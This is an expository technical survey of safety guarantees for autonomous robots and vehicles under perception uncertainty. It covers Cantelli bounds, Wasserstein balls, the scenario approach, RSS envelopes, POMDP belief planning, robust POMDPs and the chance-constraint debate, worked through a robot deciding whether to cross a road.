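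*VISION-SLS* (2026) applies the idea to learned perception. In one test, a network estimated a small self-driving car's position and heading from 64 LiDAR readings. The method fitted a bound on the network's error, then computed a path and a controller that would keep the car safe for any error within that bound. All of its runs were safe, compared with 93% for an earlier perception-based method. The guarantee is not probabilistic, but it holds only if the error bound is valid. Conformal prediction can provide a bound that holds with a stated probability.

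### Using only the mean and variance

An engineer who knows the mean and variance of the error but not its shape can use *Cantelli's inequality*. Let $e$ be the error towards the vehicle, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. For any $u \ge 0$, an error of at least $m$ makes $(e+u)^2$ at least $(m+u)^2$. The average of $(e+u)^2$ is $\sigma^2+u^2$, so Markov's inequality gives

$$P(e \ge m) \le \frac{\sigma^2+u^2}{(m+u)^2}, \qquad\text{and choosing } u = \frac{\sigma^2}{m} \text{ gives}\qquad P(e \ge m) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+m^2}.$$

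Keeping the right-hand side at or below $\delta$ requires $m \ge \sigma\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$. For a risk of 0.1%, that is 31.6 standard deviations, or 6.3 m for the robot instead of 0.62 m.

No smaller margin works for every distribution. The worst case is a sensor that is almost perfectly accurate 99.9% of the time and wrong by 31.6 standard deviations the rest of the time. A perception system that occasionally locks onto the wrong vehicle could behave a little like this.

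The resulting 0.1% is an upper limit on the risk for every distribution with the stated mean and variance. But the engineer still has to know the variance, and a test of 200 images has an 82% chance of missing a fault that occurs in one image per 1,000. The method also works poorly when the risk budget is divided among steps. Splitting 0.1% over 100 steps raises the Gaussian margin by 38% but Cantelli's margin tenfold, to 63 m.

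### Distributions near the data

A compromise is to allow every distribution that is close to the data. The usual measure of closeness is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If one sensor always reads correctly and another always reads 1 cm too high, their error distributions are 1 cm apart in Wasserstein distance, although their total variation distance is 1, the largest possible. A *Wasserstein ball* of radius $\varepsilon$ contains every distribution within $\varepsilon$ of the recorded sample.

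To find the worst distribution in the ball, Gracia and colleagues' planner moves the sampled positions nearest to the obstacle into it, one after another, until the average movement over the whole sample reaches the ball's radius $\varepsilon$. Moving a fraction $\delta$ of the sample an average distance $D$ adds $\delta D$ to that average. To keep the worst-case risk to $\delta$, the nearest fraction $\delta$ of the sample must therefore be at least $\varepsilon/\delta$ from the obstacle on average. For a risk of 0.1%, each extra millimetre of radius increases this required distance by a metre.

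The radius therefore has to be tiny, which takes a great deal of data. Gracia and colleagues' formula for $N$ independent samples is

$$\varepsilon = g + \phi\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}},$$

where $g$ limits the expected distance between the sample and the true distribution, $\phi$ is the width of the range that contains every possible value, and $\beta$ is the permitted chance that the second term is too small. Suppose the robot's distance error never exceeds 5 m in either direction, so $\phi = 10$ m, and $\beta = 0.001$. With a million samples, the second term is 19 mm and adds 19 m, so the engineer would do better with a 5 m margin that covers every possible error. With 100 million samples, it adds 1.9 m. If the recorded errors look Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the total margin is about 2.5 m before counting $g$.

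Gracia and colleagues used 100 million sample runs, which would take a robot 190 years to collect at one run a minute. The method also assumes that the robot's dynamics are linear, or that its controller can make them so, and that the full range of the disturbances is known. In return, the planner can use the same balls for any arrangement of obstacles. The table compares this planner with the better of the two earlier planners in each test. Both earlier planners received the true mean and covariance.

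| Test | Mean and covariance only | Wasserstein balls |
|---|---|---|
| Random obstacles, Gaussian noise | 25% | 81% |
| Random obstacles, non-Gaussian noise | 9% | 76% |
| Widest passage, either kind of noise | 100% | 100% |
| Passage 0.3 wide, Gaussian noise | 0% | 100% |
| Passage 0.3 wide, non-Gaussian noise | 0% | 33% |

Each figure is the share of trials in which a planner found a valid path within five minutes. In simulation, the Wasserstein planners' paths succeeded 99% to 100% of the time.

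The guarantee combines a risk limit with a confidence level. The risk limit, apparently 1%, applies to each step separately, so the guarantee for the whole run weakens as the run gets longer. The confidence is 99.9% that the balls contain the true distributions at every step, however long the run. According to Gracia and colleagues, other planners of this type treat the radius as a setting to tune. A tuned radius may work well in practice, but it doesn't guarantee, at any confidence level, that the ball contains the true distribution.

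Wang and colleagues instead assume that they know the covariances and a limit on the Wasserstein distance from a Gaussian. They correctly point out that the assumption always holds if the limit is large enough, but an engineer still needs evidence for the particular limit in use. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) has a better source for part of this evidence, because its controller keeps the robot's own state within a ball of certified size, though the ball for the robot's surroundings still has to come from data.

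### The scenario approach

The *scenario approach*, which Giuseppe Calafiore, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti developed in the 2000s, needs much less data. The engineer draws random cases and chooses a plan that is safe in all of them.

The simplest version sets the robot's margin to the largest error in $N$ independent samples. This margin is too small only if every sample falls below the true 99.9% point of the error distribution, which happens with probability at most $0.999^N$. To keep that below 0.1%, the engineer needs

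$$N \ge \frac{\ln(0.001)}{\ln(0.999)} \approx 6{,}905.$$

If the errors are Gaussian, the largest of 6,905 is typically about 0.75 m, slightly more than the 0.62 m Gaussian margin. If one in 1,000 is a gross error, the sample will probably contain several, and the margin based on it will grow to cover them.

When the plan has $d$ adjustable numbers, it can fit itself to the sample, so the engineer needs more cases. For convex problems, in which any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable, a sufficient number is

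$$N \ge \frac{2}{\delta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\right).$$

With ten adjustable numbers, keeping the risk to 0.1% with 99.9% confidence requires about 34,000 cases. Avoiding obstacles is usually not a convex problem, because averaging a path that passes a van on the left with one that passes it on the right can give a path that hits the van. Planners then need a version of the theory extended to non-convex problems, or they have to choose a side first.

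The result means that, with 99.9% confidence over the draw of the sample, the risk is at most 0.1%. The method needs no assumption about the shape or range of the errors, but the cases must be independent and come from the conditions the robot will meet. A case can also be a whole crossing, represented by its largest error. The bound then covers the joint risk directly, even when errors persist within a crossing, but the engineer needs 6,905 recorded crossings. Several thousand images from one afternoon would not be enough.

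### Safety envelopes for road vehicles

Road vehicles often use a *safety envelope*, which defines the situations that are safe enough to be in, for example by setting a minimum distance from the car in front. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a well-known set of rules, calculates such distances from assumptions about how hard vehicles can brake and accelerate. The formulas also use the other vehicles' positions and speeds, which a car can only estimate.

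Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, extend RSS with a chance constraint. They choose an envelope so that the probability of needing a larger one, if the car could observe everything, stays below a risk threshold:

$$P(\text{required envelope} > \text{applied envelope}) \le r.$$

The same idea applies to the robot at the kerb, which needs six seconds to cross. Suppose it estimates that a van is approaching at 40 km/h, with a Gaussian error whose standard deviation is 3 km/h. At 40 km/h, the van would cover 67 m while the robot crosses. For a threshold of 0.1%, the robot has to allow for 49.3 km/h, so it needs 82 m of empty road. If the true standard deviation is 6 km/h, the chance that 82 m is too short is again 6.1%.

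This threshold is not a collision probability. A car whose envelope is too small may still be safe, because the worst case that RSS assumes seldom happens. The threshold also doesn't cover a driver who breaks the assumptions about braking and acceleration. Bernhard and colleagues found that they could trade safety against performance in a simulated highway merge by changing the risk level.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes another extension of RSS. This extension compares the actions that are safe in the perceived scene with those that are safe in the true one, and uses the perception system's confidence in the scene as a lower bound on the probability that an action is safe. If a network's confidence is 99.9% but it is right only 95% of the time, that bound is invalid.

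## Planning over beliefs about the state

A chance-constrained planner usually deals with uncertainty by keeping further away from danger. A robot that can look again can also reduce its uncertainty. To decide whether another look is worthwhile, it needs a record of what it has learned so far, which in a POMDP is the belief.

### Updating a belief

Write $b(s)$ for the probability that a belief $b$ gives to state $s$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

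$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}.$$

The sum is the probability of reaching state $s'$, given the old belief and the action. The factor $O(o \mid s', a)$ is the probability of the observation in that state, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

At the crossing, a vehicle is coming with probability 0.1. A vehicle and two clear looks occur together with probability $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$, and an empty road and two clear looks with probability $0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.81225$. After two clear looks, the probability that a vehicle is coming is therefore

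$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.81225} = \frac{0.001}{0.81325} \approx 0.00123.$$

The arithmetic is simpler with odds. Each clear look multiplies the odds of a vehicle by $0.1/0.95 \approx 0.105$, and each "vehicle" report multiplies them by $0.9/0.05 = 18$. One "vehicle" report therefore outweighs one clear look but not two.

So far the state has stayed the same between looks. Suppose instead that a vehicle comes into view on an empty road with probability 0.02 between the first look and the second. The prediction step then raises the robot's belief that a vehicle is present from 1.2% to 3.1%, so a robot that waits without looking becomes less sure that the road is empty. A second look that detects no vehicle lowers the belief only to 0.34%.

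### Planning with beliefs as states

The next belief depends only on the present belief, the action and the observation, so a planner can treat beliefs as the states of a new MDP, the *belief MDP*. Nothing in this MDP is hidden, because the robot always knows its own belief. From a belief of 10%, a look leads to a belief of 1.2% with probability 0.865 and to one of 67% with probability 0.135. Weighted by these probabilities, the average is still 10%. Looking doesn't make the road safer on average, but it lets the robot cross when the belief falls to 1.2% and stay when it rises to 67%.

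Whether a look is worthwhile depends on what the robot would do with the result. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 units for a collision, 10 for giving up and 0.1 for each look. The table compares plans in which the robot crosses after a set number of clear looks and gives up at the first "vehicle" report.

| Plan | Cost if a vehicle is coming | Cost if the road is empty | Average cost at a belief of 10% |
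|---|---|---|---|
| Give up at once | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cross without looking | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| One clear look | 109.1 | 0.60 | 11.5 |
| Two clear looks | 20.0 | 1.17 | 3.05 |
| Three clear looks | 11.1 | 1.71 | 2.65 |
| Four clear looks | 10.2 | 2.23 | 3.02 |

A planner that considered only one look would give up, because looking once and then crossing is worse than giving up. Two or three looks are well worth taking, but a fourth is not. By itself, the fourth look would have no value even if looking carried no penalty, because the robot should cross whatever the result. Crossing is better than giving up whenever the robot's belief that there is a vehicle is below 1%, and a "vehicle" report after three clear looks raises that belief only to 0.23%.

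Researchers call each pair of costs in the table an *α-vector*. A plan's average cost, plotted against the belief from 0 to 1, is a straight line. The best achievable cost at each belief is the value of the lowest line there. Most POMDP solvers build up a set of these lines.

### Safe sets of beliefs

Minimising average cost doesn't guarantee safety, because the planner could accept any risk that saves enough time. A planner can add a limit on the belief, such as allowing the robot to cross only if the probability of a vehicle is at most 0.2%. Two looks that show no vehicle would meet this limit.

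A robot in the middle of the road may be safe now but have no safe action next. So as well as limiting the present belief, a *safe set* of beliefs requires that, from every belief in the set, some action keeps the next belief in the set, such as waiting when the robot is at the kerb.

The effect of this requirement depends on which observations it covers. If the robot keeps its camera on while it crosses, a false alarm can raise its belief from 0.12% to 2.2%. A rule that the belief must stay below 0.2% after every possible observation would forbid crossing with the camera on but allow it with the camera off, although the danger is the same. Planners can avoid this by limiting the probability that the belief leaves the allowed set.

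Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, apply limits both to the belief after an observation and to the predicted belief before it. Their planner grows a tree of actions and observations from the robot's current belief. It removes actions that violate the limits, along with their contribution to the averages that guide the search. Many earlier planners kept those contributions or enforced the limits only at the start of the plan, so they evaluated futures in which the robot later behaves less cautiously than it really would.

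The search can stop at any time, and the remaining actions satisfy the limits in the tree built so far. Zhitnikov and Indelman also prove that a version of the method converges in probability at an exponential rate as the search continues. But the tree contains only sampled observations, and each belief is a collection of sampled states, called *particles*. If the robot draws 100 new particles to represent its 0.123% belief that a vehicle is present, there is an 88% chance that none of them contains a vehicle. The belief then becomes zero, and no number of "vehicle" reports can raise it unless the model lets new vehicles arrive.

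### What a planner can guarantee

No algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy achieves a given value over an unlimited run. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to Madani, Hanks and Condon, who proved it with and without discounting. The best policy may need unlimited memory, so a search through policies has no maximum policy size at which it could stop.

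This limits planning much more than it limits verification. The two-look rule is a *finite-state controller*, a policy with a fixed number of memory states, because it only stores the number of clear looks so far. An engineer can verify such a controller without knowing whether a better one exists.

With a fixed number of steps, planning becomes decidable but remains hard. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, but every known algorithm may need exponential time. With two possible reports per look, 20 looks can produce more than a million histories.

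Discounting also gives bounds on the value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after step $n$ adds at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, stopping after 1,000 steps changes the value by less than 0.005 out of a possible 100. A solver can therefore get as close to the true value as needed, even though no algorithm can always decide whether that value is above a threshold. But a collision at step 1,000 barely changes the discounted value, so that value is a poor safety guarantee for a long run.

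Heuristic search value iteration computes a lower and an upper bound on the best value a plan can achieve. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) explains that the lower bound on reward comes from α-vectors that represent actual plans, and the upper bound starts from an easier version of the problem. The search follows the actions that look best under the upper bound and the observations that lead to the largest gap between the bounds, and it stops when the gap at the starting belief is small enough. Only the lower bound shows an engineer what the robot can achieve, while the upper bound limits how much more a better plan could gain.

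All these bounds take the observation probabilities as given.

### When the observation model is wrong

Suppose the detector misses 30% of vehicles, perhaps because its lens has become dirty, but the robot still computes its belief with a miss rate of 10%. The table shows that belief and the one the robot would compute with the correct rate.

| Clear looks | Belief with the modelled rate (10%) | Belief with the real rate (30%) |
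|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.16% | 3.39% |
| 2 | 0.123% | 1.10% |
| 3 | 0.013% | 0.35% |
| 4 | 0.0014% | 0.11% |

Each extra clear look makes the robot more confident and roughly triples the ratio of the true probability of a vehicle to the robot's estimate. After two clear looks, the robot's estimate is below the 0.2% limit and it crosses, although the true probability is more than five times the limit. With the right model, it would need four clear looks before crossing. The three-look plan has a cost of about 5.2 under the right model, compared with 2.65 under the robot's model.

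Like a proof about an estimated distance, a proof that the robot crosses only at beliefs below 0.2% can be correct even if the crossing is unsafe. More computation, more particles or a smaller gap between the bounds wouldn't fix this, because they would only approximate the same wrong number more closely.

The robot can't easily discover the error from its own reports either. With the real miss rate, it reports a clear road on 88.5% of first looks instead of 86.5%. Slightly lighter traffic, with a vehicle on 7.6% of arrivals, would cause the same increase, so someone has to compare the reports with what was actually on the road to tell the two apart.

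An engineer can instead ask how wrong the model may be before the policy becomes unacceptable. For the two-look rule, suppose the risk must stay at or below 0.2% per arrival. If the miss rate is too low by $\delta$, the requirement is

$$0.1\,(0.1+\delta)^2 \le 0.002, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \le 0.041.$$

The rule can tolerate a miss rate of up to 14.1%. The earlier test, with 20 misses among 200 vehicles, isn't quite enough because it puts the upper limit on the miss rate at 15.0%. A test with 200 misses among 2,000 vehicles would be enough, since it lowers that limit to 11.4%.

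*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) automates this calculation for larger problems. Its algorithm lets every observation probability differ from the model by up to $\delta$ and computes the policy's worst-case value. A larger $\delta$ can never improve that value, so the algorithm can find the largest acceptable $\delta$ by repeatedly halving the search range.

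They prove that, when the errors may depend on the history, the algorithm returns an acceptable $\delta$ within a chosen tolerance of the largest one. The theorem has several conditions:

- The policy must be a finite-state controller.
- The transition probabilities must be right.
- The run must be finite or the rewards discounted.
- The algorithm must compute each worst case exactly.
- No observation that the model considers impossible may occur.

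The last condition excludes new kinds of failure, such as a detector that starts returning an error code the engineer never modelled. The software computes the worst case to a precision of $10^{-7}$, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the computation, but the resulting error is tiny.

An observation error that greatly reduces a policy's value in one problem may barely affect it in another. In the Tiger benchmark, where an agent listens at two doors to find out which one hides a tiger, the policy can lose 25% of its value if the observation probabilities are off by 0.0149. In one version of RockSample, where a rover tests rocks from a distance, the error must reach 0.71 before the policy can lose 25% of its value, and no error reduces its value by more than about 35%.

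Two policies with the same computed risk can also differ in how much error they tolerate. Kraske and colleagues compared two rules for inspecting parts, one designed for a machine that is 99% accurate and the other for one that is about 90% accurate. Under the model it was designed for, each rule passed roughly one faulty part in 100. But the rule for the less accurate machine tolerated much more measurement error over most of the range they tested. This gives safety engineers a reason to report the tolerance along with the risk.

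### Who chooses the probabilities, and when

If the engineer has only a range for each probability, the planner can look for the policy with the best worst case. This problem is called a *robust POMDP*. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a game between the agent and an imaginary opponent called nature, which picks probabilities from the ranges to make the agent do as badly as possible. The paper shows that the guaranteed value depends on when nature picks the probabilities as well as on the ranges.

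Their example is a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown probability that stays the same throughout the flight, so nature chooses it once. Wind also makes the drone drift, but the wind keeps changing, so nature chooses again at each step. In an intermediate case, a city may try out several places for its no-fly-zone monitors and then settle on one, which fixes the drone's chance of detection from then on.

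One of their small models shows why the difference matters. The agent is in one of two hidden situations, X or Y, and must choose action $a$ or $b$:

| Situation | Action $a$ pays | Action $b$ pays |
|---|---|---|
| X | 200 with probability $p$ | 100 with probability $1-p$ |
| Y | 100 with probability $1-q$ | 200 with probability $q$ |

Nature chooses $p$ and $q$ between 0.1 and 0.9. Before acting, the agent sees one of two equally likely signals. After the first signal, the situation is X with probability 0.9 and Y with probability 0.1. After the second signal, the situation is certainly Y.

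Suppose nature has to choose $p$ and $q$ before the signal and keep them. The agent's best policy is to choose $a$ with probability 1/3 after the first signal and 7/10 after the second. The two cases contribute to the average payoff as follows:

$$\underbrace{31\tfrac{2}{3} + 5q}_{\text{first signal}} \;+\; \underbrace{35 - 5q}_{\text{second signal}} \;=\; 66\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The value of $p$ makes no difference, and the effects of $q$ cancel because a low $q$ hurts the agent after one signal and helps it equally after the other.

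If nature can choose again after the signal, it sets $q$ to 0.1 after the first and 0.9 after the second. The effects no longer cancel, and the same policy earns only about 62.7. The agent's best response is to choose $a$ with probability 2/3 after the second signal, which guarantees $65\tfrac{1}{2}$. An engineer who assumed a dented blade when the problem was wind would therefore report a guarantee that doesn't hold. The opposite mistake gives a conservative guarantee, because nature can make the same choice every time.

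In standard fully observed models, including interval MDPs, the two assumptions give the same value. These models are *rectangular*, which means that nature's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choice for any other. Bovy and colleagues explain that an agent that sees the state can act optimally without memory. It behaves the same way whenever it returns to a state, so nature has no reason to change its choice there. When the state is hidden, the agent's action depends on what it has observed. In the example, the agent acts differently in situation Y depending on the signal, so the most harmful $q$ also depends on the signal. The example's model is rectangular too, so the two values differ because the state is hidden.

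The order of moves can matter as well. In another of their models, action $a$ gives a reward of 300 with probability $p$ and action $b$ gives 300 with probability $1-p$, with $p$ again between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature chooses $p$ in response to the action, the agent can guarantee an expected reward of only 30. If nature has to choose first, the agent can guarantee an expected 150 by tossing a coin. This model has no hidden state. The order matters because $p$ affects both actions, so the model isn't rectangular. For the robot at the kerb, it makes sense to let nature move second when modelling drivers who react to the robot, and first when modelling fog that was already there.

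Published methods don't always make these assumptions clear. Bovy and colleagues classified six earlier papers and found that four let nature change its choice after seeing each action, while two made it choose once at the start. One of the four defined its problem with a fixed model but used an algorithm for a changing one.

The gap between fixed and changing errors may be small in practice. Kraske and colleagues studied a simplified rover that checks the texture and grain size of sand before driving over it. When each observation probability could be off by 0.1, the worst value was 0.852 with fixed errors and 0.847 with errors that could change with the rover's memory. On Tiger and the other standard benchmarks they tested, random sampling found fixed errors that did as much damage as changing ones. The computing time for changing errors grows polynomially with the size of the model, while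 the known limit for fixed errors is exponential. An engineer can therefore start with changing errors and do the harder calculation for fixed errors only if the result is too pessimistic.

### Policies for a list of possible models

Several recent methods handle the fixed case by extending multiple-environment MDPs, which list the candidate models, to include hidden states. Bovy, Probine and colleagues give the example of conservation experts who disagree about how an endangered bird population will respond to protection. If nobody can justify a prior over the experts, the planner looks for one policy that does well under every expert's model.

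One method makes the choice of model part of the hidden state. Nature then chooses only the starting belief, and the planner can use heuristic search value iteration with an extra optimisation step for that choice. The method has been used to compute policies for multi-model versions of standard benchmarks.

Brice and colleagues proved that planning for a list of models over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, as it is for a single model. Their algorithm was significantly faster than the earlier one. The planner keeps a separate belief for each model and drops a model when an observation is impossible under it. Observations from a noisy detector rarely rule out a model. If the robot's detector has a miss rate of 1% under one model and 10% under another, every sequence of reports is possible under both.

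The best policy may have to be random. In one of Brice and colleagues' examples, tossing a coin to choose between two actions guarantees an average reward of 0.75 in both models, which no single action can do. With $n$ models, the planner never needs to mix more than $n$ deterministic policies. This guarantee averages over the coin toss, which matters for safety. After the toss, the robot follows one of the policies, which may do worse than the guarantee in the true model.

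Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, gave up searching for the best policy so they could handle much longer lists of models. Their algorithm finds the model in which the current finite-state controller does worst, adjusts the controller to do better there, and repeats. In a small example, an agent had to get past an obstacle in one of three places while the wind pushed it off course. Each controller designed for a single place hit the obstacle at least once on average in one of the other models. A robust controller with only two memory states had at most a 2% chance of hitting it once, wherever the obstacle was. The method scaled to more than 100,000 models. It can't guarantee that the controller it produces is the best one, but it computes that controller's worst value over the whole list, which a safety engineer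 needs more than proof of optimality.

The list still has to contain the true model. Suppose the engineer of the crossing robot lists two models, one in which misses are independent and one in which a parked lorry hides 10% of oncoming vehicles for as long as the robot stays there. In the second model, every plan that crosses after a run of clear looks costs at least 10.9, so giving up at once is better. But a planner that searches more widely will find a strange plan that waits for a single "vehicle" report among many clear ones and then crosses. In the second model, the detector sees a vehicle either every time or never, so a single report must be a false alarm, which proves that the road is empty. The plan also works well in the first model, because so many clear looks outweigh one "vehicle" report. But on a street with two parked lorries, which neither model covers, a van that appears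 briefly in the gap between them would produce the same reports, and the robot would cross.

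## One decision judged by the three methods

Suppose the people responsible for the robot accept a risk of at most 0.001 and ask whether the two-look rule meets that limit. The answer depends on whether they measure the risk per arrival at the kerb or per crossing.

### Risk per arrival and risk per crossing

The model checker gives a risk of 0.001 per arrival, which just meets the limit. A chance constraint applied on arrival gives the same figure, because it also averages over everything the detector might report. A limit on the belief applies later, when the robot is about to cross. By then the robot has had two clear looks, and the probability that a vehicle is coming is 0.00123, which exceeds the limit.

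Out of 100,000 arrivals, the robot crosses on 81,325 and stays at the kerb on 18,675. It crosses in front of a vehicle 100 times. The two figures divide those 100 dangerous crossings by different totals:

$$\frac{100}{100{,}000} = 0.001, \qquad\qquad \frac{100}{81{,}325} \approx 0.00123.$$

When the robot sees something and doesn't cross, that arrival counts as safe in the average, but the arrivals when it does cross are no safer as a result.

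The gap between risk per arrival and risk per crossing is larger where the robot seldom crosses. On a road where a vehicle is coming on 90% of arrivals, the same rule has a risk of 0.9% per arrival and 9.1% per crossing. If the robot also tossed a coin and stayed put on tails, its risk per arrival would halve, but its risk per crossing would stay the same.

The verdict depends on when the engineer applies the limit, not on any difference in the facts. A model checker can compute the risk per crossing by dividing one probability by another. A chance-constrained planner restarted after the two looks would begin from a belief of 0.00123 and reject the crossing.

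Uncertainty about the detector matters more here. If the miss rate is 15.0%, the upper end of its interval, the risk is 0.0023 per arrival and 0.0028 per crossing, so the rule fails all three tests.

### The argument against averaging

Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, argue that a conventional chance constraint hides risk. Their argument has four steps:

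1. A chance constraint limits the probability that a whole path is unsafe, given what the robot believes when it makes the plan. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) still defines it over whole runs in this way.
2. This probability is an average over the observations the robot might receive. They affect it only through the actions they lead to, and they drop out of the calculation if the planner fixes the actions in advance.
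3. The average can therefore meet the limit even if some observations would reveal that the robot is in great danger.
4. The robot will know which observation it received, so the limit should hold after each one.

They give an example with three equally likely observations, after which the robot's probability of being safe is 10%, 100% and 100%. The average is 70%, so the plan meets a 70% safety requirement, even though the robot would be 90% likely to be unsafe after one of the observations. The later planner by Zhitnikov and Indelman therefore applies its limits throughout the plan, not only at the start.

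The mathematics is right, but the last step of the argument depends on when the observation arrives. In the example, the robot acts first and observes afterwards. Its chance of being safe is 0.7 whether or not it looks, and the plan has only one step, so the robot has no later decision to improve after a bad observation. At the kerb, the robot looks before it decides whether to cross, so the argument is much stronger there.

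Zhitnikov and Indelman also object that a chance constraint becomes harder to meet as the plan gets longer, because the robot has to stay safe at every step. But the risk does accumulate over those steps, and a separate limit on each belief does not control the total risk.

The experiments give the belief limit only qualified support. A simulated robot drove past an obstacle towards a goal, 50 times with each method, with a required safety probability of 90%. When it planned one step ahead, it collided in 2 runs with the belief limit and in 19 with a chance constraint. However, the belief limit is stricter because it requires all 100 sampled beliefs to reach 90%, while the chance constraint requires only their average to reach it. The robot also stayed further from its goal with the belief limit. A fairer test would tighten the chance constraint until the robot made equal progress with both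 methods.

With two-step plans and a 70% requirement, the robot collided in 12 runs with the belief limit and in 11 and 13 with two versions of the chance constraint. Relaxing the chance constraint to allow for the longer plan raised the collisions to 20 and 24. The belief limit had a clearer advantage in speed. In the two-step test with a 90% requirement, planning with it took about 360 seconds in total, compared with 1,900 for the more exact chance-constrained planner and 445 for a faster approximation.

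### Spending the unused allowance

An averaged limit can also permit behaviour that nobody would want. A robot that requires three clear looks has a risk of 0.0001 per arrival, which leaves 0.0009 of its allowance unused. It could also cross after 1% of the "vehicle" reports it gets on its first look, when the probability that a vehicle is coming is 67%. This would raise its averaged risk to 0.001, which is still within the limit. An optimiser could choose this rule to save time.

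*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) calls this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction" and gives the example of a rover choosing between two tunnels. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks would cause 10 units of damage. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, so the expected damage in tunnel A is 8 after a "rocky" reading and 2 after a "clear" one. The average is 5, which is exactly the limit on expected damage. The best plan under that limit enters tunnel A whatever the sensor reports. But if the rover replans after a "rocky" reading, it applies the limit of 5 again, and the expected damage of 8 exceeds it, so the rover departs from its original plan and takes the other tunnel.

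Their remedy is to check the limit at every belief the rover could reach. At each one, the expected damage so far plus the expected damage still to come must stay within the original limit. The check still averages over the states the rover may be in, but no longer over what it might observe.

On a larger version of the cave problem, a planner with only the averaged limit broke the stricter requirement in 50% of runs. Ho and colleagues' planner never broke it, but its average reward was 1.03 instead of 1.61. It lost much less reward on one version of the RockSample benchmark, earning 11.77 instead of 11.98. Their algorithm may run forever on some problems, because showing that a policy meets the limit can require searching infinitely far ahead.

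An averaged limit is at least consistent if the planner adjusts the remaining allowance as events unfold. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, prove that a plan that meets their conditions for being the best at the start is still the best later under the adjusted limit. They also show why people may reject the result, using the example of a person who wants to limit the expected share of time they spend broke to 30%. Winning the lottery is so unlikely that what happens afterwards barely affects the average, so the best plan is to squander the winnings.

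### The case for the averaged figure

For the public, the averaged figure is the accident rate. If a fleet of robots arrives at 100,000 kerbs a day and uses the two-look rule, it will make about 100 dangerous crossings a day, whatever each robot believed at the time. A city can compare this figure with its accident records. A limit of 0.001 per crossing doesn't determine the number of accidents, which also depends on how often the robots cross.

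A limit on every belief can also rule out the safer plan. Suppose the robot can cross the street in two places. The first has a narrow traffic island halfway. On 99% of trips, the robot crosses there with a risk of 0.0001. On the other 1%, a van stops beside the island and blocks its view. The robot then has three options:

| Action on the island | Risk of a collision |
|---|---|
| Wait | 0.004 |
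| Go back | 0.005 |
| Go forward | 0.006 |

With a limit of 0.001 on every belief, the robot has no permitted action. A planner that avoids any chance of getting into this position must use the other crossing, where the risk is 0.0009 on every trip. But if the robot uses the island and waits whenever a van blocks its view, its average risk is only

$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.004 \approx 0.00014.$$

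The limit on every belief has made the robot more than six times as likely to have a collision.

Zhitnikov and Indelman's method can allow a chosen share of observation sequences to break the limit. Setting that share at 1% would permit the island route. But this setting controls only how often the robot may break the limit, so the risk on those occasions could be 0.4% or 40%. Adding an averaged limit would keep the total risk under control.

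Chong and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty in an example by Haviv. Half the time, a system enters a condition in which bad events take up 20% of its time, whatever anyone does. Otherwise, a manager chooses between two options, and the more profitable one has bad events 10% of the time. If a 12.5% limit applies to the average across both cases, it rules out the more profitable option, because the average would be 15%. The manager has to give up profit to offset a bad condition that they already know did not occur. If the limit applies to every outcome, no plan can meet it, because the 20% case is unavoidable. Chong and colleagues conclude that limits should apply only to what decisions can control. For the robot on the island, that would mean choosing the least dangerous action left and limiting how often it gets into that position.

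### Limits that discourage looking

A limit on the belief can also give the robot's operator a reason to avoid information. Suppose the limit is 0.2%, so the robot may cross after two clear looks. A third look has a 5.1% chance of returning "vehicle", which would raise the belief to 2.2% and force the robot to stay. If the operator loses 10 units when the robot stays and 100 when it hits something, crossing at a belief of 2.2% loses 2.2 units on average, 7.8 fewer than staying. The third look therefore adds about 0.4 units (5.1% of 7.8) to the operator's average loss, even if taking it uses no resources, so the operator would do better to skip it.

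*Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints* (Pozzi, Malings and Minca, 2020) describes the same incentive for managers who must repair a structure when its probability of failure exceeds a threshold. A rational manager may refuse a free inspection, or even pay to avoid one. The paper discusses penalties that align the manager's losses with society's. If the robot's operator lost 1,000 units in a collision, the operator would also want the robot to stay when its belief is 2.2%, and the third look would be worth having.

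This problem doesn't arise if the planner applies an averaged limit only once, before the new observation, because the robot can always ignore the observation and follow its old plan, which still meets the limit. The problem can return if the planner applies the limit again after each observation. For example, a planner that may break a rule 5% of the time loses that allowance once it knows exactly when it would break the rule.

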